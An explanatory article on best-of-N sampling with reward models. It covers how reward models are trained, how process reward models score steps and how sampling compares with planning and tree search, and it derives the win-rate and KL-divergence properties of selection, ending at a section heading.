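# Best-of-N Sampling with Reward Models as a Substitute for Search in Language Generation

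## How best-of-N sampling works

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. A program sends the same prompt to the model, called the generator, N times. A second model, called the reward model, scores each answer, and the program returns the one with the highest score. The reward model is trained on examples to predict how good an answer is, but its score only approximates the quality that a user cares about, called the true reward. Although best-of-N only chooses among finished answers, in ordinary text generation it can provide much of the benefit of methods that plan or search while an answer is being written.

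Reranking is older than large language models. Machine-translation systems of the early 2000s produced lists of candidate translations for a second model to reorder, and *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025) traces best-of-N selection to 2005 work by Charniak and Johnson on sentence parsing. At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the procedure to summaries of Reddit posts. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, applied it to school math problems, and Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, to answers that a model wrote after browsing the web. Nakano and colleagues also call the procedure rejection sampling, a term that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reserves for the related practice of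 fine-tuning a model on the selected answers.

### Why one prompt gives many answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is a fixed list; for the early Llama models from Meta, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, put the size at about 32,000 tokens. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token on the list, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the end of the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and continues until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. The prompt together with the part of the answer written so far is the prefix. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prefix before it:

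P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a billion possible two-token answers. Each sampled token changes the prefix for the next one, so a small early difference can lead to very different answers. If one solution to a word problem opens with "Let x be the price" and another with "First add up the", the model computes all later probabilities from different text. Some solutions go wrong early, and Cobbe and colleagues observed that the models of their time had no mechanism for correcting their own errors, so these solutions soon became unrecoverable. Sampling a new solution from the start gives the model another chance to avoid the error.

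A setting called the temperature controls how random the draws are. The model's raw output for token i is a number zᵢ, and at temperature T the token's probability is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and at T = 0 software always picks that token. Best-of-N is pointless at T = 0 because the N answers would be the same apart from numerical noise.

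Cobbe and colleagues used temperature 0 when the model had one guess and 0.7 when it had 100. Nakano and colleagues chose 0.8 after human evaluations. More recently, *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) reports sampling up to 128 answers per problem at 0.7, drawing each token only from the most likely tokens that together hold 80% of the probability. Cobbe and colleagues also stopped fine-tuning their generator after two passes through the training problems, because further training made the sampled solutions too similar.

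### How a reward model learns to score

Developers build most reward models from trained language models. They replace the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, the score, and train the result on judgments about answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of the numbers the model uses internally to represent the prompt and the answer. A Llama model with seven billion parameters uses 4,096 of these numbers.

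The judgments often come from people who compare two answers to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of such comparisons. When asked whether they knew who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. Stiennon and colleagues gathered 64,832 comparisons of summaries, and the judgments were noisy. On a subset, the hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Lambert also points out that a preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the other answer.

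For each comparison, the training procedure computes a loss, a number that it tries to make small:

loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

Here r is the reward model's score, log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The sigmoid converts the difference between two scores into a number between 0 and 1, which is treated as the predicted probability that a person would prefer the first answer to the second. This assumption is known as the Bradley-Terry model. If the two scores are equal, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by two points, σ gives 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by two points, σ gives 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training changes the model's weights to lower the average loss, which widens the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. The correction from each pair is proportional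 to 1 − σ(difference), which is large when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round and close to zero when it already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

The reward model's training loss depends only on the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores therefore leaves the loss unchanged, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. As a result, a score of 1.4 on one prompt need not mean a better answer than a score of 0.9 on another, as Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) note in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*. This doesn't affect best-of-N, because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

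When a program can check answers, each answer gets its own label, so nobody has to compare pairs of answers. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, marked each solution right or wrong by its final number, and trained a model, which they called a verifier, to output the probability p that a solution is correct. The usual loss is −log p for a correct solution and −log(1 − p) for an incorrect one. A reward model trained on final results is called an outcome reward model. A known flaw of its labels is that they count a solution as correct even if it reaches the right number through faulty reasoning.

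### Scoring each step

A process reward model scores the steps of an answer as well as its end. To train one, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark each step of solutions to competition-style mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. The training set contained 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The labels stopped at the first incorrect step, so for a wrong solution they add only the location of that mistake to what an outcome label gives. Human labels on this scale are expensive. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes an automatic substitute in which the generator completes the solution from a given step and a program checks the final answers. The accuracy of those completions replaces a human judgment of the step.

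Best-of-N needs one score per answer, so when a process reward model scores each step, a developer has to combine the step scores, and the rule for combining them can determine which answer wins. Suppose two solutions have four steps each. The model gives the steps of the first solution probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.97 of being correct, and it gives every step of the second a probability of 0.80.

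| Rule | First solution | Second solution | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the steps | 0.83 | 0.80 | First |
| Lowest step | 0.40 | 0.80 | Second |
| Product of the steps | 0.36 | 0.41 | Second |

If step scores are averaged, a solution can score well with three strong steps and one that is probably wrong. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which is the probability that every step is correct if the step probabilities are accurate and each is conditional on the earlier steps being correct. The product also tends to be lower for longer solutions, since each extra step multiplies it by a number below one. *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* uses the mean. In preliminary experiments for *From Correctness to Utility*, the lowest step score gave better selections than the mean. There is no settled rule, so a difference in results between two process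 reward models may partly come from how their step scores were combined.

Process reward models can also score unfinished answers. Tree search needs these scores because it branches from partial answers, but best-of-N does not need them.

### The procedure, with an example

Given a prompt x, a generator and a reward model r, best-of-N has three steps:

1. Draw N complete answers y₁, …, y_N independently from the generator.
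2. Compute the score r(x, yᵢ) of each answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

"Independently" means the generator starts from the prompt alone each time, so no answer affects another. Suppose the prompt is "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. How long is the journey?" The answers and scores below are made up.

| Draw | Answer | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour 25 minutes. | −0.6 | No |
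| 2 | 1 hour 35 minutes. | 1.1 | Yes |
| 3 | 9:40 to 10:40 is one hour, and 35 minutes more makes 1 hour 35 minutes. | 2.3 | Yes |
| 4 | 9:40 to 10:40 is one hour. 10:40 to 11:15 is 45 minutes. The journey takes 1 hour 45 minutes. | 2.6 | No |

With N = 3, the procedure returns the third answer, which is correct and shows its working. The fourth answer is laid out just as neatly but contains a subtraction error. It still scores 0.3 higher than the third, so with N = 4 the procedure returns a wrong answer, even though two of the four candidates are correct. Under the sigmoid, a lead of 0.3 corresponds to only a 57% predicted chance that a person would prefer the fourth answer to the third. Selection uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.3 has the same effect as a lead of 3.

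Real reward models make mistakes of this sort. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with minimal edits, then looked at the edited versions that were shorter than the originals. Human evaluators preferred these versions 76.4% of the time, but the larger of two reward models scored them higher only 62.6% of the time, which suggests that the model was biased towards longer summaries.

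### What the method needs and what it costs

Best-of-N needs only samples from the generator and a score for each. It doesn't require the generator's weights or token probabilities, so it works with a commercial model that returns only text. It also requires no further training of the generator. Liu and colleagues count this among its main advantages, since developers can add best-of-N to almost any model, including one already trained with reinforcement learning on the same kind of reward. The method still needs a trained reward model, but a developer can use an existing one or prompt a general-purpose language model to act as the judge.

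Stiennon and colleagues mainly pursued an alternative, training the generator against the reward model by reinforcement learning, which took about 320 GPU-days for a model of 6.7 billion parameters. Best-of-N avoids this training but requires more computation for every prompt. If answers average L tokens, it generates N × L tokens and makes N scoring passes. With N = 64 and answers of 300 tokens, it generates 19,200 tokens and makes 64 scoring passes to return one 300-token answer. Nakano and colleagues set N to 4, 16 or 64, Cobbe and colleagues generally used 100, and Stiennon and colleagues used values from 8 to 512.

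Scoring an answer is faster than writing one. The generator has to run once for each new token, in order, whereas the reward model can process a finished answer in a single run. Process reward models can do this too. Lightman and colleagues obtained all the step scores of a solution from one pass. If the reward model is as large as the generator, scoring takes roughly as much arithmetic per token as writing, but the hardware can work on all the tokens at once. A smaller reward model also reduces the arithmetic.

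The N answers can also be generated in parallel, because none depends on another. On a server with spare capacity, sixty-four answers may take little longer than one. Jacobson and colleagues explain why the waiting time still tends to grow with N. A batch finishes only when its longest answer does, and the longest of sixty-four answers is on average longer than the longest of four. Running more answers together can also make each token take longer to generate. If the server cannot hold all N at once, some must wait, and the total time moves towards the sum of the individual times.

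## Why choosing among whole answers can stand in for planning

Planning means choosing an action by working out where it is likely to lead. A chess program plans when it tries out moves and replies before committing to a move. Best-of-N doesn't weigh the consequences of a word before the answer is complete. But a complete answer shows what its early words led to, so comparing complete answers also indirectly compares ways of beginning. This is often good enough for text because the writer knows exactly what each action will do, which makes writing an unusually simple planning problem in that respect.

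### Writing as a decision process

Researchers usually describe a planning problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward and a transition function, also called the dynamics, which gives the next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, whatever happened before. Chaudhari and colleagues fit text generation into this scheme. The state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the transition adds the token to the end:

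next prefix = prefix + token

The prefix already contains everything written so far, so the Markov condition holds automatically.

Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, use the same process with a reward that arrives only when the answer ends. They define the value of a prefix as the average reward that the generator would earn by continuing from it:

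V(prefix) = E[ R(complete answer) | prefix ]

The value of a half-written solution is E[R], the average reward R over all the ways the generator might finish it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the generator reaches a correct answer 30% of the time from some half-written solution, its value is 0.3. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole reasoning step as one action, which shortens the sequence of actions but leaves the dynamics the same.

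Chess and robotics fit the scheme too, with much less convenient dynamics.

| | Text | Chess | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prefix | The position on the board | Positions and speeds of the joints and nearby objects |
| Action | The next token | A legal move | A command to the motors |
| What determines the next state | The token alone | The move and the opponent's reply | The command, friction, contact and chance |
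| How a planner finds the next state | Append the token | Apply the rules and guess the reply | Run a physical or learned simulation |
| Taking an action back | Delete the token | Possible in analysis, not in the game | Often impossible |

When a programmer cannot write down how actions change the state, the planner has to learn it. The essay *EfficientZero* describes how DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero does this with a neural network that predicts the next state and reward from a state and a hypothetical action. MuZero has to run this network for every action it evaluates. In text generation, a line of code can produce the next state by joining the new text to the existing text.

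A plan can also be simpler when the dynamics are deterministic. Suppose a player makes a move, a coin lands, and the player then names the side that came up. A player who watches the coin always wins, but one who has to write down both moves in advance wins half the time. When chance or an opponent affects the next state, a good plan has to be a rule for responding to what happens. When every action has one certain result, the player can work out beforehand everything that watching would reveal, so some fixed sequence of actions does as well as any rule. In text generation, a fixed sequence of actions is an answer, so the best possible answer is also an optimal plan.

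Keeping the best of many complete samples would go wrong in chess because the opponent chooses half the moves. Suppose a program plays out 100 imaginary games from the current position, picking both sides' moves at random, and keeps the game it wins most quickly. That game probably contains a terrible reply that a real opponent is unlikely to make. In language generation, the model writes the whole answer, so if the best of 100 sampled answers is good, the user gets exactly that answer.

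### Random shooting

Control engineers use the term "random shooting" for planning by sampling whole sequences of actions. *Which Model to Trust* (2021), a comparison of learned dynamics models on control tasks, presents it as a short algorithm. A program draws N sequences of actions from a uniform distribution. For each sequence, it uses the dynamics model to predict the resulting states one step at a time and adds up the rewards. It then keeps the sequence with the highest total. The tutorial *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes the simplest form of random shooting as one round of sampling and selection, with no refinement afterwards.

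Best-of-N is the same procedure with tokens as the actions. Appending each token replaces predicting the next state, and one score at the end replaces the sum of rewards. *LLMPC* (2025) combines the two in a control setting, where a language model samples several plans, a cost function ranks them, and the program applies the best. Best-of-N is therefore a crude planning method. Cobbe and colleagues' improvements on school math problems from sampling and reranking were gains from planning, so language models benefited from planning before tree search arrived.

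Random shooting works better for text than for robots partly because the program returns the same text that it scored. The score may be wrong, but there is no error from simulating the dynamics. A robot's simulated path is only a forecast, and the results in *Which Model to Trust* depend heavily on the accuracy of the dynamics model.

The larger difference is where the sequences come from. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* warns that the number of samples random shooting needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the input. Uniform sampling would be hopeless for text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible 300-token sequences has more than 1,300 digits, and nearly all of those sequences are gibberish. Best-of-N is practical because the generator has been trained to put most of its probability on the tiny fraction that are readable and relevant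 to the prompt. The same tutorial recommends doing something similar in control by estimating a distribution over good action sequences and sampling from it.

Training has therefore already done much of the work that a planner would otherwise do. Planning may add little beyond best-of-N, though how much it adds depends on the generator. Games provide some evidence that the gain is small. Xiang and colleagues reproduce results by Jones (2021) in which a board-game program's strength climbs with the amount of search and then levels off, while more training raises the whole curve. *Non-myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (2024) points out that if the generator were perfect, a single sample would be the best solution and there would be nothing to plan. For generators that make errors, the same paper argues that model predictive control, in which a program looks ahead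 and chooses again at each step, needs fewer samples than drawing whole sequences and ranking them.

### What the substitution requires

Best-of-N can replace planning only if, among other conditions, the dynamics are known, as they are when each action only adds to the text. This condition is easy to overlook when the text is meant to do something. When a model writes a program, for example, the effect of each token on the program's text is known, but the effect of running the program is not.

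Best-of-N also requires that discarded attempts have no lasting effects, because it throws away all but one. Text generation meets this requirement, since a discarded draft wastes only computation, but a discarded attempt at booking a flight may leave behind a ticket that somebody has to pay for.

The argument for choosing among whole answers assumes that the next state depends only on the model's own tokens and that no outside information arrives partway through. Xiang and colleagues note that a model with tools must call the tool and add its response to the prefix, and that agents working on software or websites can change their surroundings. In these cases, the argument no longer applies as it stands.

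The final score has to rank good answers above bad ones often enough to help. The generator's own probability requires no reward model and works to some extent with a few samples, but it fails as a target for serious search because it is only loosely related to quality. Once a phrase has appeared several times in a row, a language model tends to give high probability to another repetition, so the most probable long texts can be loops of a single phrase. A more thorough search for probable text finds these loops more reliably.

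Finally, the generator must sometimes produce a good answer. If it does so once in a million attempts, 64 samples will include a good answer only about 0.006% of the time, and no reward model can help when they don't. The odds are far better on many problems. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters on mathematics and tested it on 500 competition-style problems. The model solved about 40% of them when it always chose the most probable token, but at least one of 64 sampled answers was correct for close to 85%.

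Xiang and colleagues use the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad to explain why a generator might almost never begin in the right way. A line rotates about one point of a finite set until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot. The task is to show that the line can start so that it uses every point as a pivot infinitely often. The solution is a few sentences long and requires no advanced knowledge, yet only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. It begins by choosing a line that divides the points roughly in half. The purpose of this choice becomes clear only later in the proof, so a person who writes that first step understanding why it is there already knows the rest. Published solutions leave out the exploration and failed attempts that led to the idea, so a model that imitates them gets little practice at finding such openings. The problem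 is no easier for having dynamics as simple as those of any other text.

### Why a prefix can still be hard to judge

A program can know what the next prefix will be without knowing how good it is. To calculate a prefix's value exactly, it would have to consider every way of finishing the answer, and the number of ways multiplies with each further token. Chaudhari and colleagues list the size of the action space among the special difficulties of applying reinforcement learning to text. MuZero faces the same problem with far fewer actions. *EfficientZero* explains that even with a perfect model of the dynamics, a program could look only a very short distance ahead before there were too many branches to follow. MuZero therefore uses another network to estimate the value of a state without following every branch.

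If a program had the exact value of each prefix under the best possible continuation, it wouldn't need to search. It could append each candidate token to the current prefix, look up the value of the result, and keep the token that gives the highest value. Planning in text is hard almost entirely because those values are hard to get.

A small arithmetic puzzle shows how hard it can be to judge a partial answer from its visible state. The task is to go through the numbers 4, 7, 9, 14 and 23 in order, deciding whether to include each one, so that the included numbers add up to 30. The effect of each decision on the total is easy to predict, and anybody can check a finished answer by addition. If the first decision is to include 4, the total is still well short of 30 and nothing looks wrong. But no selection from the other four numbers adds up to 26, so the attempt has already failed. Leaving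 out 4 keeps two solutions open, 7 + 23 and 7 + 9 + 14.

In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) use a version of the knapsack problem to prove that generating a valid answer can be hard even when checking one is easy. Their generator gives every string a nonzero probability, and a program can check a finished string quickly. Producing a valid string is still NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that have no known fast method.

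Researchers also mean different things by a good prefix. The process verifier that Botta and colleagues define outputs 1 if any valid continuation exists and 0 otherwise. The value that Manvi and colleagues define is an average over what a particular generator would write. A prefix can therefore pass the verifier and still have a low value. Botta and colleagues trained a small language model on strings of balanced brackets and collected unusual prefixes after which it made a mistake. All of these prefixes had a valid completion, but the model found one only about 33% of the time. When the researchers deleted the last eight tokens and let the model continue, it succeeded 79% of the time. The deleted tokens had created a prefix that was unfamiliar to the model, which made mistakes more likely.

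The meaning of a process reward model's scores depends on how its training data was labeled. Labels from sampled completions estimate the average result that the generator of those completions gets from a given step, while human labelers mark whether the reasoning is correct so far. The two kinds of label can disagree, because a generator can usually fail to reach the right answer even from a correct step.

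### Whether tree search adds ability or only speed

Xiang and colleagues point out that best-of-N wastes work because it doesn't judge partial solutions. The generator finishes a solution even after a fatal mistake in the second line, and it may write the same correct opening dozens of times. With a process reward model, a program can stop a failing attempt early and return to any earlier prefix that looks promising, and these two operations are enough to build any tree search.

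Xiang and colleagues argue that tree search is, in theory, only more efficient than parallel sampling, not a "fundamental capability shift". In one experiment they cite, on a number puzzle, it was nearly four times as efficient. Manvi and colleagues similarly argue that best-of-N could explore as much as any other method if N were large enough, but that the necessary N is impractical.

A tree search that extends prefixes with the generator's own tokens can only return text that the generator could also have produced in one go. The probability of that may be small, but it isn't zero, so with enough independent draws the same text will appear among the candidates. If both methods use the same final score and the text scores highest, both will return it.

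Whether this substitution is practical depends on how many draws it needs. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the generator gets each step right with probability 1/2, and one wrong step spoils the answer. A complete answer is then correct with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A program that samples complete answers until one passes a perfect check needs 1,024 answers on average, or 10,240 steps. If the program could instead check each step perfectly and redraw it until it was right, it would need an average of two draws per step, or 20 for the whole solution.

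Botta and colleagues prove the general form of this result for strings of D tokens, with two equally likely tokens at each position and only one valid string. Sampling complete strings takes an average of D × 2ᴰ calls to the generator, while checking after each token takes 2D. For thirty tokens, that is more than 32 billion calls compared with 60.

Xiang and colleagues are right about which answers are reachable, but sampling whole answers is exponentially less efficient than working step by step, so with limited compute it can fail on problems that the step-by-step method solves. A developer who samples 100 complete answers to the ten-step problem has about a 9% chance of finding a correct one, and at thirty steps the chance is negligible. The step-by-step method solves both problems easily.

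The same theory also shows when step checks offer no such shortcut. In another proof, Botta and colleagues hide a secret string of D − 1 bits inside the generator. The generator picks its first D − 1 bits by fair coin flips, then sets the last bit to make the number of ones even if the earlier bits match the secret and odd otherwise. The task is to produce a string with an even number of ones that the generator could write. An algorithm learns nothing from querying shorter prefixes, and querying a full-length guess tells it only whether that guess was right. So the number of calls any algorithm needs roughly doubles with each added bit.

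A step check that uses only the rule about even numbers would not help here, because any unfinished string can still end with an even number of ones. The check would need to have access to the secret. Similarly, a perfect step check solves the knapsack puzzle with very few calls to the generator, but it has to determine whether a given selection can still reach the target, which is the original hard problem in another form. Botta and colleagues count calls to the generator but not the computation the check requires. In the worst case, then, the exponential work has only moved from the generator to the check.

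Best-of-N remains competitive in practice partly because good generators get each step right far more than half the time. The table compares the two methods on a ten-step solution, assuming perfect checks for both.

| Chance that a step is right | Chance that a complete answer is right | Average steps drawn with a final check | Average steps drawn with step checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 10,240 | 20 |
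| 0.90 | 35% | 29 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 11.1 | 10.1 |

As the generator improves on a given problem, the advantage of checking every step falls from a factor of 512 to about 2.6, and then to about 1.1. This is the strongest argument that best-of-N already captures most of the gains, but it depends heavily on difficulty. Tree search becomes useful again when problems are longer or have harder steps.

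Choosing among complete answers also has an advantage even when the checks are perfect. Suppose a generator produces every three-bit string equally often, and a string is valid if it contains at least one zero. If a program samples complete strings and returns the first valid one, each of the seven valid strings appears about 14% of the time. If it checks each bit as it goes, it rejects nothing until the string begins with 11, when it must accept a final 0. As a result, 110 appears 25% of the time and each of the others 12.5%. Botta and colleagues prove this for strings of any length. The difference matters to someone who wants a fair sample of what the generator would have written, though not to someone who needs only one valid proof.

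### When the checks make mistakes

Perfect checks are rare outside formal proofs and simple puzzles, and checking errors affect the two methods differently. If each of the ten steps is now right with probability 0.9, a complete answer is right with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Suppose a final check is wrong for 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the program returns the first answer that passes. Of all sampled answers, 0.349 × 0.9 = 31.4% are right and pass, while 0.651 × 0.1 = 6.5% are wrong and pass. The returned answer is right with probability 31.4 / (31.4 + 6.5), or 83%.

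If a step check also errs 10% of the time, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of sampled steps are right and pass, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% are wrong and pass, so an accepted step is right with probability 81/82, or 98.8%. All ten steps have to be right, which happens with probability 0.988¹⁰, or 88%. If the step check errs 30% of the time, an accepted step is still right 95.5% of the time, but all ten are right only 63% of the time.

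| Method | Correct answers returned | Average steps drawn |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 35% | 10 |
| Final check that errs 10% of the time | 83% | 26 |
| Step check that errs 10% of the time | 88% | 12 |
| Step check that errs 30% of the time | 63% | 15 |

With these numbers, the step check gives better answers than the final check as long as it is wrong less than about 15% of the time. Above that rate, the program saves computation but returns worse answers. A step may be easier to judge than a whole solution, but the step check has ten chances to miss a mistake.

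The same step check can also be used on complete answers. Suppose the program generates all ten steps before checking any of them and returns the first answer in which every step passes. With the 10% error rate, it returns a correct answer 88% of the time, exactly as in the step-by-step version, but it draws about 73 steps on average instead of 12. The view of Xiang and colleagues holds exactly here, because the two methods use the same information and return equally good answers, and early checking only reduces the number of steps drawn by a factor of about six. The improvement from 83% to 88% came from the better information in ten separate judgments, which best-of-N can also use.

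Trained checks can be more accurate than the ones in this example. Botta and colleagues trained small verifiers that correctly classified 93% of held-out bracket strings and 96% of partial answers in a programming task. They caution that accuracy probably depends on how unfamiliar the prefix is. This is a particular concern for search, because a program that repeatedly rejects the generator's usual continuations and samples others may end up with prefixes unlike those in the verifier's training data.

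The calculations rest on three assumptions, all of which real systems violate to some degree. The first is that each step has the same probability of being right, whatever came before, but real problems have hard steps and easy ones. The second is that a wrong step ruins the answer, but some models correct their mistakes. The third is that complete answers are independent of each other. They are sampled independently, but the generator may still make the same mistake in most of them because it has misunderstood the problem.

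The least realistic assumption is that the check makes a fresh, independent error each time, since a trained reward model normally gives the same text the same score. Suppose each step has one right and one wrong continuation, and the check has a fixed verdict on each, with a 10% chance of being wrong. It will then reject both continuations at 9% of steps, however often the program redraws them. Over ten steps, 61% of attempts get stuck at some point. If the program accepts either continuation to move on, it loses the benefit of the check at that step. A final check with equally fixed verdicts still leads to a correct answer about 76% of the time, down from 83% with independent errors. Although it can permanently reject the one right answer, it doesn't block the search at an early step.

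## How selection changes the distribution of answers

For a given prompt, best-of-N turns the generator's distribution over answers into a new one. The new distribution depends only on N, the generator and how the reward model ranks the answers, so calculating it doesn't require knowing whether the higher-ranked answers are better.

### The winner's score

Let F(s) be the probability that a single sampled answer scores s or less. The best of N scores is at most s only if all N of them are, and the draws are independent, so

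P(best score ≤ s) = F(s)^N

Suppose 90% of the generator's answers score s or less. A single draw scores above s 10% of the time. The best of four draws does so with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The best of 16 does so 81% of the time, and the best of 64 almost always does.

Percentiles are easier to work with than scores. Write u for an answer's percentile, the fraction of the generator's answers that score no higher. If ties have probability zero, a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between u = 0 and u = 1. The winner's percentile is below t with probability t^N, and differentiating gives a density of N·t^(N−1). Best-of-N therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its percentile:

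q(y) = p(y) · N · u(y)^(N−1)

Here p is the generator's distribution and q is the distribution of returned answers. With N = 4, an answer at the very top of the reward ranking becomes four times as likely and the median answer half as likely. With N = 16, the top answer becomes 16 times as likely and the median answer about 1/2,048 as likely. The percentile at which an answer's probability stays the same rises from the 63rd to the 83rd.

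### How often the winner beats a single draw

Without ties, the best-of-N answer scores higher than a single draw from the same generator with probability N/(N+1), which is 80% for N = 4 and 98.5% for N = 64. To see why, suppose the generator writes N + 1 answers. One of them, picked at random, is the single draw, and best-of-N chooses among the rest. Each answer is equally likely to have the highest score, so the single draw wins with probability 1/(N+1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that N/(N+1) is the most best-of-N can achieve when ties are possible and count as half a win.

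This result holds however bad the reward model is. Even if it gave each text a fixed random score, the best of 64 would score higher than a single draw 98.5% of the time. A high win rate is evidence of quality only if the judge is not the reward model that selected the answers.

### How far the distribution moves

KL divergence measures how far q has moved from p. It is the average, over returned answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one:

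KL(q‖p) = E_q[ log( q(y) / p(y) ) ]

For continuous scores, the ratio is N·u^(N−1), so the divergence is log N plus N − 1 times the winner's average value of log u. That average comes from the winner's density:

∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · log u du = −1/N

The result is

KL = log N − (N−1)/N

If the winner were always at the very top, where the ratio is N, the divergence would be log N. Winners usually fall slightly short of the top, which lowers the divergence by nearly one nat when N is large. The formula depends only on N, so researchers can compute it without estimating any probabilities. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to calculate a divergence of about 10 nats for their largest experiment, where N was 60,000.

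Many papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound when the same answer can come up more than once. Their example is a generator that writes 0 or 1 with equal probability and a reward model that prefers 1. Best-of-N returns 1 unless all N draws are 0, so it returns 1 with probability 1 − (1/2)^N. This is less than double the original probability for any N, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 nats for N = 64.

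The bound can be proved in general by lining up all possible answers from the lowest score to the highest along the interval from 0 to 1, with each answer given a stretch as long as its probability. Sampling from the generator is then the same as picking a random point and returning the answer whose stretch contains it, and best-of-N is the same as picking N random points and returning the answer for the highest one. The KL divergence of the highest point's distribution from that of a single random point is exactly log N − (N−1)/N. Turning a point into an answer discards its position within the stretch, and discarding information cannot increase KL divergence (the data-processing inequality), so best-of-N's divergence from the generator is at most this value. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses this inequality to extend the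 bound to cases where different answers have the same score.

The correction is tiny for long answers. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the generator's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at N = 64 is less than 0.01 nats. The correction matters for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", for which they found that the formula's estimate was far too high even at N of about 20. Published plots that use the formula therefore tend to understate how much best-of-N gains for a given divergence.

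### Why each gain costs more than the last

The average winning score depends on the shape of the score distribution. If the scores are normally distributed, the average of the largest of N draws has no simple formula, but numerical integration gives it to any accuracy. *Expected values of normal order statistics*, a table for small samples, lists it as 1.029 standard deviations above the generator's mean for N = 4.

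| N | Average winning score | √(2 log N) | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of beating a single draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.88 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Going from 4 samples to 16 adds 0.74 standard deviations, while going from 16 to 64 adds only 0.58. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that makes the cost of further gains easy to calculate:

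average winning score ≈ (0.2069 · log(log N) + 0.942)⁴

If reward scores are normally distributed, the best of about 4 samples scores one standard deviation above the mean on average. Raising that average to two standard deviations takes 27 samples, three takes roughly 450 and four takes roughly 18,000. The second standard deviation multiplies the number of samples by about 7, the third by about 16 and the fourth by about 40.

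The column headed √(2 log N) is an upper bound with a short proof. Let M be the largest of N standard normal draws and t any positive number. The value exp(tM) is one of the N values exp(t·z), so it cannot exceed their sum, and each of those values averages exp(t²/2). The average of exp(tM) is therefore at most N·exp(t²/2). Because the exponential curves upwards, exp(t·E[M]) is no larger than the average of exp(tM). Taking logarithms gives

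E[M] ≤ (log N)/t + t/2

and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log N), where it equals √(2 log N). The ratio of the true average to this bound approaches 1 as N grows, but slowly. In a simulation at kexue.fm with N = 4,096, the average was about 3.63 and the bound 4.08.

Gains in score follow a different curve when scores are not normally distributed. A verifier that outputs a probability cannot give a score above 1, so its gains eventually stop. If unusually high scores are more common than in a normal distribution, large samples bring larger gains. The win probability is the same in every case as long as there are no ties.

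### The link to reinforcement learning

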